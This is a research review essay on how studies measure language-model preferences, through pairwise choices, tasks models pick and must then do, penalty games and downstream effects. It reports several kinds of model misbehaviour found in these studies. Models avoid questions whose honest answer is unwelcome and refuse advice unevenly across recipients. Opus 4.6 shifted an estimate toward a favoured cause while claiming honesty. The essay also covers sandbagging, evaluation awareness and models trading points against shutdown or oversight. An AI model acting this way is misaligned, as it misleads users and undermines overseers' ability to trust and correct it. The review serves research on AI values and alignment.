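When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. They regard this as an artefact of averaging. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, failed the mixture test in all 12 sets but passed it after averaging. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so sets that all pass the test will still pass when averaged, but sets that fail it may also pass. Averaging over presentation order is still a reasonable way to remove position bias, while averaging over severity combines answers to different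 questions. The researchers did both at once, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Some cycles may come from a rule for comparing options that involves neither noise nor several orderings. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to reveal one such rule in people. Three of them offered a 7/24 chance of $5, a 9/24 chance of $4.50 and an 11/24 chance of $4. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and so will prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. But the difference in probability between the first and the third is too large to ignore, so they will choose the third for its better odds. For an agent that always followed this rule, the left-hand side of the inequality above would equal 2, twice the limit.

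*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 openly available models on five sets of gambles like these, each in six formats. It found majority cycles in 330 of 6,000 triples (5.5%) after averaging over presentation order. Of these, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts and 108 ran the other way. The rule may explain part of the pattern, but choices that fit it don't prove that a model uses it.

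Unlike the moral choices, most sets of gambles fitted a mixture of orderings, on average 25 of 30 at a low temperature and 28 at a high one. Song and colleagues caution that raising the temperature pushes every choice towards 50%, and pure coin-flipping passes the mixture test. Passing is therefore weak evidence of several orderings unless the choices are also fairly decisive.

They also tested whether showing models their ten most recent choices made later choices more consistent. The average number of sets that fitted a single ordering fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. One might have expected a rise, because a model that draws on several orderings could stick with the one it started with.

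### Letting the model decline to choose

All of these experiments required a choice between two options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced choice records confident and conflicted answers in the same way. If a model has no preference among several options, its answers may depend on position or wording, and cycles in those answers are weak evidence about its values.

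*Mind the Gap* asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, and allowed "equal" or "depends" as answers. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. In 3,000 detailed dilemmas with the same options, Llama models still mostly picked a side, Gemma 3 (4B) answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and some small Mistral models were almost always neutral.

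The researchers calculated rankings from decisive answers alone, so allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed comparisons on which a model had no firm view. This brought models' principles closer to their forced choices. For Llama 3.1 (405B), the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models made too few decisive choices to rank the values reliably. The resulting near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that a model's principles and decisions conflict.

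Neutral answers can be misleading too. A model might answer "depends" because it is indifferent, can't compare the options, or was trained to avoid taking sides. Models may also fail to give a neutral answer when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models were given a set of preferences and had to work out which of two bundles those preferences favoured. Both answered correctly whenever the preferences determined the answer, but almost never replied "can't decide" when they didn't.

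GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by country, a well-known result about models' values, depended on the answer format. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a second scale, which added "no preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair, so all the countries received the same score.

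Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that forced choice largely produced the ranking. That interpretation is too strong if the forced answers consistently favour the same countries, as they did in the independent rerun of the exchange-rate experiment. GPT-4o may decline to rank lives when it has that option and still be biased when forced to choose. The neutral answers better predict how it will answer questions about the value of lives, but the forced ones may be more relevant if it has to allocate a single donated organ.

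### Format changes larger than differences between countries

Khan and colleagues also tested changes in question format that should not affect the answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries. A researcher using these surveys to decide which country's values a model shares could therefore reach a different conclusion by reversing the answer options.

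The models were also unstable in a more practical task, rating job applicants' cover letters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each letter in two versions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six contrasts tested. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, although they had chosen these roles because they should not lead to different views of a good letter. If a model ranks letters consistently within each role but differently between roles, pooling its answers across roles will make it seem to switch between orderings at random, even though the prompt determines which one it uses.

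## Letting models choose tasks they then have to do

In most experiments so far, the model's answer had no consequences for it. Economists worry about this with people too, since someone who says they would pay for a gym membership may not do so when the bill arrives. Their usual remedy is incentive-compatible elicitation, which sets up a choice so that the chooser does best by answering truthfully.

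### Making the answer count

The easiest way to do this is to offer two options and give the chooser the one they pick. Someone who prefers tea then has no reason to ask for coffee. Asking someone to name a price takes more care. If a mug is worth $8 to a buyer and the seller charges whatever price the buyer names, the buyer should name less than $8 to save money. The seller can instead ask for the most the buyer would pay, draw a price at random, and sell at that price only if it is no higher than the buyer's figure. A buyer who says $6 might then miss the chance to buy at $7, and one who says $10 might have to pay $9, so the best answer is $8.

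Both methods work only if the chooser cares what it gets. A language model has no use for a mug, but an experimenter can make it do the task it picks, so that work takes the place of money as the stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did this with 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then started on the option it had picked. There were three experiments:

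| Experiment | The two options | Choices per model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same kind of task with n items or 2n items | 900 |
| Questions | Two questions of different types, from a set of 200 in the style of the website Quora | 900 |
| Professional work | Two tasks from different industries, from a set of 180 | 720 |

The professional tasks came from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic office and technical work. Finishing them would have been expensive, so the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens. The models weren't told this before they chose. However, for some tasks, the prompt mentioned reference files to come but told the model to begin work in the same reply, before any files could arrive. A model that noticed this had some reason to doubt that it would have to do the task.

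### Separating a task's appeal from its position

Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term, α, for position bias:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(first) − u(second) + α)))

A positive α favours whichever option comes first. The researchers report utilities and biases in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A 600-point gap therefore gives odds of 10^1.5, or about 32 to 1, of choosing the better option, which is a 97% chance.

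Suppose a model values task X 200 points above task Y and has a bias of 200 points towards the first option. If X comes first, the gap is 400 points and the model picks X 91% of the time. If Y comes first, the bias cancels X's advantage and the model picks X half the time. The average of the two gaps, 400 and 0, is the true difference of 200. The researchers randomized the order of the options instead of running every pair both ways, so they had to estimate one bias for each model from all its choices. This works as long as the bias is roughly the same for every pair.

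Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias of 964 points on the professional tasks, which means it would favour the first of two equally attractive tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second. The size of the bias averaged about 100 points for models that reasoned before answering. For the others, it averaged 230 on questions and 417 on professional tasks. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning made position bias stronger, but they compared each model with itself, whereas these averages compare different models.

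### Dull work and unwelcome answers

The experiment on length used three tedious tasks (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, mostly ranging from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. For each model, the researchers estimated how often it picked the shorter version at different output lengths and averaged these rates over the range. The gap is the average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones. A model that picked the shorter version 80% of the time on tedious tasks and 50% of the time on creative ones would have a gap of 0.3. A model that disliked long answers equally on both kinds of task would have a gap of zero.

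The gap tended to grow with capability, as measured by an index that combines scores on several benchmarks. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Among the reasoning models, the more capable ones chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative tasks.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but capable models might instead be avoiding mistakes. Every item in the tedious tasks has a right answer, and models had to answer without showing any working. A model converting 160 temperatures has twice as many chances to make an error as one converting 80, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A tedious task that is very hard to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help distinguish the two explanations.

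For the experiment on questions, the researchers first told the models to write about anything they wanted. Another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. They then had a model write Quora-style questions that might have prompted such essays, and added 20 of these "leisure" questions to 180 real ones of nine types.

Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other type. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next, and all 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments or recommendations. The gap between the most and least popular types was typically more than 600 points.

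To find out which properties of a question mattered, the researchers also had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column below converts their estimates into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of picking it |
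|---|---|---|
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |

Wang and colleagues interpret the −310 as covert sycophancy. They think training on human ratings once made models flatter users openly and may now make them avoid questions that call for an unflattering answer.

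That interpretation is plausible, but the labels are also consistent with others. The 15 features don't include the type of question, and models strongly avoid ethical judgments, which often have unwelcome answers. The "unwelcome" label may therefore partly reflect a dislike of giving moral verdicts. The main analysis also used each model's own labels, and whatever makes a model avoid a question could also make it apply the "unwelcome" label. The same problem affects the researchers' argument that a strong aversion to questions that only the model itself labels "unwelcome" supports their conclusion. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same question, one in which the asker hopes for the honest answer and one in which the asker dreads it.

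On professional work, the models favoured professional, scientific and technical services and avoided real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less in their rankings of industries than in their rankings of question types, with median correlations between two models of 0.53 and 0.79 respectively.

### Whether capable models have fewer cycles

More capable models had fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. On questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning their fitted choice probabilities were further from 50%. The correlation between capability and preference strength was 0.51 on questions and 0.55 on professional tasks.

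The two trends are partly the same thing, because a model that chooses more decisively produces fewer cycles by chance. The trend in cycles also depends on position bias. The researchers removed this bias when they measured preference strength, but they counted cycles in the raw answers, where the bias alone can produce them.

When Wang and colleagues excluded models with biases of 200 points or more, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. A correlation based only on ranks weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On professional tasks, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which was also not significant.

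The researchers consider the unfiltered results more representative, since a model whose preferences cycle is incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for a user who asks each question once, because someone could exploit such cycles by choosing the order of the options. But the filtered results are better evidence of whether capable models rank tasks more consistently, and they give moderate support for this on questions and hardly any on professional work.

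### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want models to do dull work, since customers pay for it. Many of the models were also trained intensively in coding, yet they prefer abstract reflection to fixing a computer problem. Nothing obvious in training explains why a model would dislike real estate.

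This suggests that developers didn't intend the preferences, but training could still have produced them. The human writing that models first learn from contains plenty of complaints about tedious work and few about writing metaphors. Developers also train their models to have a character, and a thoughtful, curious character might well choose a question about memory over one about a printer.

Comparing each model with its base model, the version trained only to predict text, would help show where the aversion to tedious tasks comes from. If the base model already avoided them, the aversion would probably come from human writing. If the aversion appeared only later, some part of the later training would have caused it. The researchers had no base models to compare and list this as a limitation. Meta has released a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a small comparison is possible. However, this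 was the least capable model in the study, which makes it poorly suited to studying preferences that grow with capability.

The labels are a problem here too. Real estate tasks might rely more on missing reference files or have longer descriptions, and a model could avoid them for those reasons rather than because they concern real estate. Language models also produced the leisure questions and the essays behind them. Models may choose these questions because they can answer them fluently with no risk of being wrong, which would be less surprising than a preference for free time.

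### Whether work is a cost to a model

Tedious work tires people and takes time they could spend on something else. A language model doesn't get tired between conversations, and it has no free time to lose. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens a model produces, but they accept that this is only a stand-in. Their results also count against treating length as a drawback, because the more capable reasoning models tended to choose longer creative tasks.

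The amount of extra work a model will accept to avoid a task is a poor measure of how strongly it wants to avoid that task. An experimenter could offer a choice between writing metaphors and sorting, then lengthen the metaphor task until the model switched to sorting. But if the model enjoys writing metaphors, in the sense that it chooses to write more of them, lengthening the task makes it more attractive, and the model may never switch.

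The choices still show what a model does when its answer determines its next task, which stated preferences do not. An agent with a queue of jobs faces much the same situation. But the choices can't establish that the model chose because of the work to come. A model might pick "metaphors" over "alphabetical sorting" out of verbal habit and then do whatever it had picked. To test this, one could give a model the same pairs of tasks with and without requiring it to do the one it picks. If its choices were the same in both conditions, having to do the work would have made no difference to them.

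A model's choice between two tasks also doesn't show whether it would prefer to do neither. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of forced choice but adds the option of declining, with a utility fixed at zero, so a negative utility means that the model would decline the task. The experiment runs every pair in both orders and varies whether the work benefits a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. If tedious tasks had positive utilities when a user needed them and negative ones when nobody would read the result, it would be misleading to say simply that the model dislikes tedium.

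Models might also choose differently because they suspect a test. Wang and colleagues think this threatens their results less than those of most evaluations, because models must do the tasks they choose and few of the choices have an obviously right answer. The second reason is stronger for metaphors and Roman numerals than for obscene or harmful questions, where a model can easily guess which choice looks better.

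There is some evidence, from settings other than task choice, that models' suspicion of being tested affects what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a blogger who writes as cheema, discusses Anthropic's behavioural audits of its Claude models. Anthropic's analysis of the models' internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits did not concern task preferences, so the size of the effect on those preferences is unknown.

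### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic measures its models' task preferences, partly because these preferences could matter morally, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, its cards for Claude 4 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covered only five task properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

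*Task Preferences*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, describes pairwise choices among 3,600 synthetic tasks. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices of all the models tested. Mythos Preview was the first model with a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that leave room for independent exploration. But correlations like these don't show whether a model likes difficult tasks because they are difficult or because they tend to be more interesting for other reasons.

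Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes a test that addresses this problem more directly. The company generated families of tasks that differed in only one property and measured how often the model chose each version over tasks from a fixed reference set. A separate 50-round tournament ranked 3,640 realistic tasks.

Like all earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.1 preferred less harmful tasks, and its lowest-ranked tasks involved sabotage, harassment and manipulation. It also preferred tasks that let it decide the outcome, and tasks that call for invention over ones that reproduce existing knowledge. Its favourites included reasoning about AI alignment, urgent requests for help and mathematical problems with a deadline.

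Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful tasks, so that result is unsurprising. The preference for invention is more interesting because, as Anthropic notes, it is further from anything the training covers. It also resembles the preference for creative tasks that Wang and colleagues found with a different method.

However, only Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 clearly had this preference. Anthropic's other recent models mostly lacked it, so it is probably not a general feature of capable models. Preferences also differ in smaller ways between releases. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 did not avoid tasks presented coldly or contemptuously. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the welfare assessment of the newer Mythos 5.2 as containing few surprises.

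Wang and colleagues count the system-card tests as measuring revealed preferences. Anthropic says that the model chose between tasks in the Mythos 5.1 tests but doesn't mention it doing them, so these results may be closer to stated preferences.

The company also asked what models would give up for changes to their own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations or having a say in experiments on themselves. Mythos 5.1 almost never accepted a change that meant causing people more harm than a brief annoyance. When a change meant being less helpful, it chose the change in 25% of trades, compared with 14% to 41% for the other models.

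Those figures overstate how much the model acted in its own interest. When Mythos 5.1 chose the change over helpfulness, it reasoned in 71% of responses that the change would also benefit users. When Anthropic removed all such responses, the rate fell from 25% to 13%.

### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested similar trade-offs with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The prompt tells the model to maximise its points but adds a penalty for picking 3, such as shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities or more human oversight. In another version there is no penalty, but picking 2 earns free time. The severity of the penalty or the amount of free time ranges from 0 (none) to 10.

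The game builds on experiments by Keeling and colleagues (2024), who used descriptions of pain and pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. Some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". Mikaelson and colleagues hoped to prevent this by naming concrete events and including severity 0, at which a model that understands the game has no reason to avoid picking 3.

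They asked each model to play 50 times at each of the 11 levels and fitted a logistic curve:

ln( P(3) / (1 − P(3)) ) = b₀ + b₁ × severity

The model switches at a severity of −b₀/b₁, where it is equally likely to pick either option. If b₀ is 4 and b₁ is −0.8, the model picks 3 about 98% of the time at severity 0, half the time at severity 5 and 2% of the time at severity 10. At severity 5, avoiding the penalty is worth about as much to the model as the point it loses by picking 2, so its preference can be measured in points even though they can't buy anything.

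Eight models each played six versions of the game, for 48 combinations. Severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them (48%), and 15 (31%) had a switching point within the range. By a stricter standard that also considered the size and steadiness of the change, only 5 (10%) showed meaningful trade-offs, while 26 (54%) showed no trade-offs. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack a unified preference structure.

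The results don't support such a broad conclusion. A model that picks 3 at every severity makes no trade-off, but its choices are consistent with caring only about points. It is also following the instructions in the prompt. A model that cared about shutdown but didn't believe a number game could cause it would make the same choices. It is also unclear what a shutdown with a severity of 5 out of 10 would be, so a model may respond erratically to the scale because the question is confusing.

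The researchers also compared a final round with one that had more rounds to follow. A model that avoids shutdown only to keep earning points should stop avoiding it in the final round. The results did not fit this purely strategic explanation, but that alone doesn't show the models valued staying on for its own sake.

No model faced shutdown, so these were stated preferences about imaginary penalties. An experimenter could impose a milder penalty, such as less computing time for the rest of a task, and show the model beforehand that the penalty is real.

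## Testing whether measured preferences predict other behaviour

A utility function fitted to a model's choices usually predicts other choices of the same kind. The function would matter much more if it also predicted what the model does when it isn't asked to choose.

A consistent ranking doesn't guarantee that a model's measured preferences will predict its other behaviour. Someone may have firm views about which of two foreign football teams deserves to win the league, yet do nothing to help either of them. That person ranks the outcomes but isn't motivated by them, because being motivated by an outcome means acting differently to bring it about. Pairwise questions can't show whether a model is motivated by the outcomes it ranks, because all it does is answer.

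### What a fair test needs

One test is to ask a model how motivated it is to do a task and then measure how well it does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o, rate their motivation for many tasks from 0 to 100. Average correlations between these ratings and the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, ranged from 0.33 to 0.41. The models also tended to choose, and then carry out, the tasks they had rated higher.

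But the tasks differed. A model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion will also do it badly, because no model could do it well in one reply. In the blog post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Christopher Ackerman suggests that such a rating may just be the model's forecast of its own performance.

A fair test therefore keeps the task the same and changes only the outcome that good work would bring about. It also needs a task on which the model can do better than it does by default. Not every task allows this. Ackerman found that demanding a model's absolute best effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. If a promised reward also had no effect on those tests, we could not tell whether the model was indifferent to the reward or already doing its best.

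### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test that meets both conditions on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities with Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were political proposals and the saving of various numbers of animals or of people from different countries or religions. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. The main experiment then went as follows:

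1. Take one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one of the same type from the bottom third.
2. Give the model the same writing task twice, as a competition entry. In one prompt, a sponsor promises to fund the first outcome if the entry wins. In the other, the sponsor promises to fund the second.
3. Show both texts to three other language models, which don't know about the outcomes, and have them vote on which text is better or declare a tie.

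GPT-5.4 mini, for example, might write an essay on cycle lanes to save 60 giant pandas and another on the same topic to save one cockroach. The other tasks were abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

Zhou and Ackerman used the same judges to test whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, won by the text from the prompt named first.

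| Difference between the two prompts | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

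The plea for effort reliably improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Preferred outcomes did so in none.

The judges tended to favour longer texts, and the plea lengthened essays by about 17 words and failure reports by about 66. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that the plea also made the essays' arguments deeper and the translations more fluent. Preferred outcomes produced no reliable change in any of these features.

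### What the result rules out

The 95% confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so their effect must be far smaller than that of asking for effort. Even 53.6% would mean very little in practice, because more than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties and the preferred outcome would win only about three more comparisons in every hundred than it lost.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models also had room to improve, because a plea for effort had produced texts that easily beat others, and the texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than the beaten ones.

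A reader of Ackerman's post objected that the models could probably tell the offer was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of competition did change the quality of the writing. This reply is not decisive, because training may have made models wary of any text about, say, bioweapons, whether or not they believe a sponsor will pay for them. Ackerman's stronger reply was that when the models reasoned in writing, they took the offer at face value much more often than they questioned it.

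The conclusion is also narrower because Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes separately and did not include them in the rankings. A model would almost certainly rank funding a bioweapon below saving a cockroach, so a ranking that included both would have predicted some of the differences in quality. The experiment shows that utilities don't predict effort among outcomes that are mostly benign or politically contested.

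Models may also respond to outcomes they dislike more than to ones they like. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to the political proposals, where the models seem to have written worse for the policies they ranked lowest, such as a national ban on abortion. This explanation came after the fact and rests on a small part of the data. Nahum and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, however. Telling models that a task was futile or meaningless reliably made their work worse, while encouragement, rewards and threats had mixed effects. (The prompt about futility told the model that there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction.)

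### Preferences that show up in advice

A ranking that doesn't affect how hard a model works may still affect what the model tells people. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested for both effects. They had five unnamed frontier models compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and judge which had the more positive impact on the world. They then looked for effects of these preferences in separate conversations.

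The models' measured preferences predicted their advice very well. When a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to, the models' recommendations correlated with their earlier preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These high correlations mostly show that the models gave consistent answers to two versions of nearly the same question. A model that rates one charity as doing more good than another should recommend it to someone who asks where to donate. The $100,000 prompt even included an instruction to give more money to "more useful" recipients.

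The pattern of refusals is more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse more often for some recipients than others. All five models refused to give advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Preference may not be the cause, since low-ranked recipients may also be more controversial, and developers train models to be careful with controversial subjects. Either way, a user would get less help with some recipients than with others and might not know why.

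Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models' preferences affected the quality of their work. In one experiment, the user would win $1,000 for a named recipient if the model correctly answered a yes-or-no question about a passage. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference.

For the model with the strongest effect, accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with preference but rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, so it can be high even when one of them hardly changes.

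Preferences had no detectable effect on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The tasks were general research questions and hacking challenges. In the hacking test, each model made 400 attempts for recipients it liked and 400 for recipients it disliked. If each attempt had an 80% chance of success, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 5 percentage points between the two success rates, so the test could have missed a small effect. Slama and colleagues note in a later abstract that they didn't directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

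### How the two experiments fit together

Slama and colleagues' tasks may have left little room for extra effort, particularly the yes-or-no questions, which the models answered with almost no reasoning. Zhou and Ackerman showed that preferences don't improve work even when there is room for improvement. Their smaller checks on mathematics, coding and image generation found no reliable effect either. Zhou and Ackerman concluded from these tests that apparently misaligned preferences "are not necessarily a safety concern", but the tests all measured how well the models did a task. The results on advice and refusals show that the conclusion doesn't hold for all behaviour. A model that ranks lives by nationality may translate equally well whoever benefits, and still give biased advice on where to send aid.

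Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences when a user needs something done, in which case the preferences could matter more where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from training text, strong enough to determine a choice between options but not to guide a plan. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that elicited preferences do not directly carry over to games that models play with others.

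Some newer results suggest that outcomes do influence models when the link between an answer and its outcome is direct. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one case, where an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest.

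Betley and colleagues also found that models' stated preferences affected choices that were supposed to be random. They asked models to pick randomly between two leisure activities to settle a disagreement among friends. GPT-5.5 more often picked activities that it had rated highly when asked separately, with a correlation of about 0.8. The bias disappeared when the model could use a coin-flipping tool.

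A third experiment measured persistence by counting how many times each model tried to send bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, before giving up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked donations to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 15 recipients, so the weakest of these correlations could be due to chance. Models might also give up sooner on a recipient that seems legally risky.

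These experiments used different models from Zhou and Ackerman's, which could explain some of the difference. The difference may also arise because a model can see which estimate of giraffe spots will produce the good donation, whereas a better essay only improves the odds of winning. One could test this by promising the donation for something the model fully controls, such as writing at least 400 words.

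### Recovering the cost of a mistake

Another approach is to infer a model's preferences from the same kind of decision one wants to predict. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical diagnosis, where the preferences are about which mistakes are worse.

Suppose a doctor starts treating patients for a disease when the chance that they have it reaches 20%. At that point, treating and not treating must seem equally bad:

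0.2 × cost of a missed case = 0.8 × cost of a needless treatment

A missed case is therefore four times as bad as a needless treatment in the doctor's view. But this calculation depends on what the doctor believes. If the doctor says 20% but thinks the chance is one in three, a missed case is only twice as bad. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which the same behaviour fits different combinations of goals and reasoning.

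Yamin and colleagues dealt with this by asking for beliefs as well as decisions. They gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, children with a fever, and babies who wouldn't stop crying. In separate prompts, each model estimated the probability of a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then fitted a random utility model to find the penalties for errors and deferrals that best explained the choices. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a needless diagnosis, 4 for a missed case and 0.4 for a deferral, the best policy is to defer whenever the probability is between 10% and 60%.

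The researchers also asked each model directly what costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its estimated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own earlier estimate in the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Recovered costs | Recovered costs, estimate included |
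|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The weights the models said they gave to each kind of error described their decisions poorly. The models generally said a missed case was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. An auditor who only asked a model about its priorities would therefore misunderstand how it makes diagnoses.

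The comparison favours the recovered costs, though, because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the medical settings. This behaviour is consistent with a very low cost of deferral, but also with a habit of deferring without weighing costs.

Errors in the estimated probabilities could also affect the results. Adding random errors of about 10% changed the typical recovered cost ratios by no more than 2.5%, but random errors tend to cancel out. A model that always understated the risk would distort the results more.

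Including the probability in the prompt made the models more consistent, but it also changed their apparent preferences. They deferred less, as if deferring had become less desirable. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether giving a model the true probability would correct its beliefs without changing its preferences. The improvements calculated on that assumption had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26).

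Telling the models which costs to use only partly worked. The recovered costs usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5's recovered costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1's did so more often than any other model's.

The researchers also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the requested costs exactly. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs inferred from each model's decisions after the instruction. Those decisions were the same ones being predicted, so the 0.91 is not a forecast. It suggests that the instruction worked mainly by changing how the models weighed mistakes, and that predictions failed when models did not fully adopt the requested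 costs.

### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han compared models' stated principles with their choices across a wider range of subjects. They wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and several scenarios for each. They measured how often a model endorsed a principle across ten wordings of the general question, and how often it chose the option that fitted the principle in the scenarios. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

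Some of the questions and their matching scenarios test different preferences. One question asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays "Peter" and must choose between a very attractive woman and one who earns more. A model could consistently believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the higher earner. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, the blogger lydianottingham objects to this role-play and to a test that counts a forced choice between "he" and "she" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

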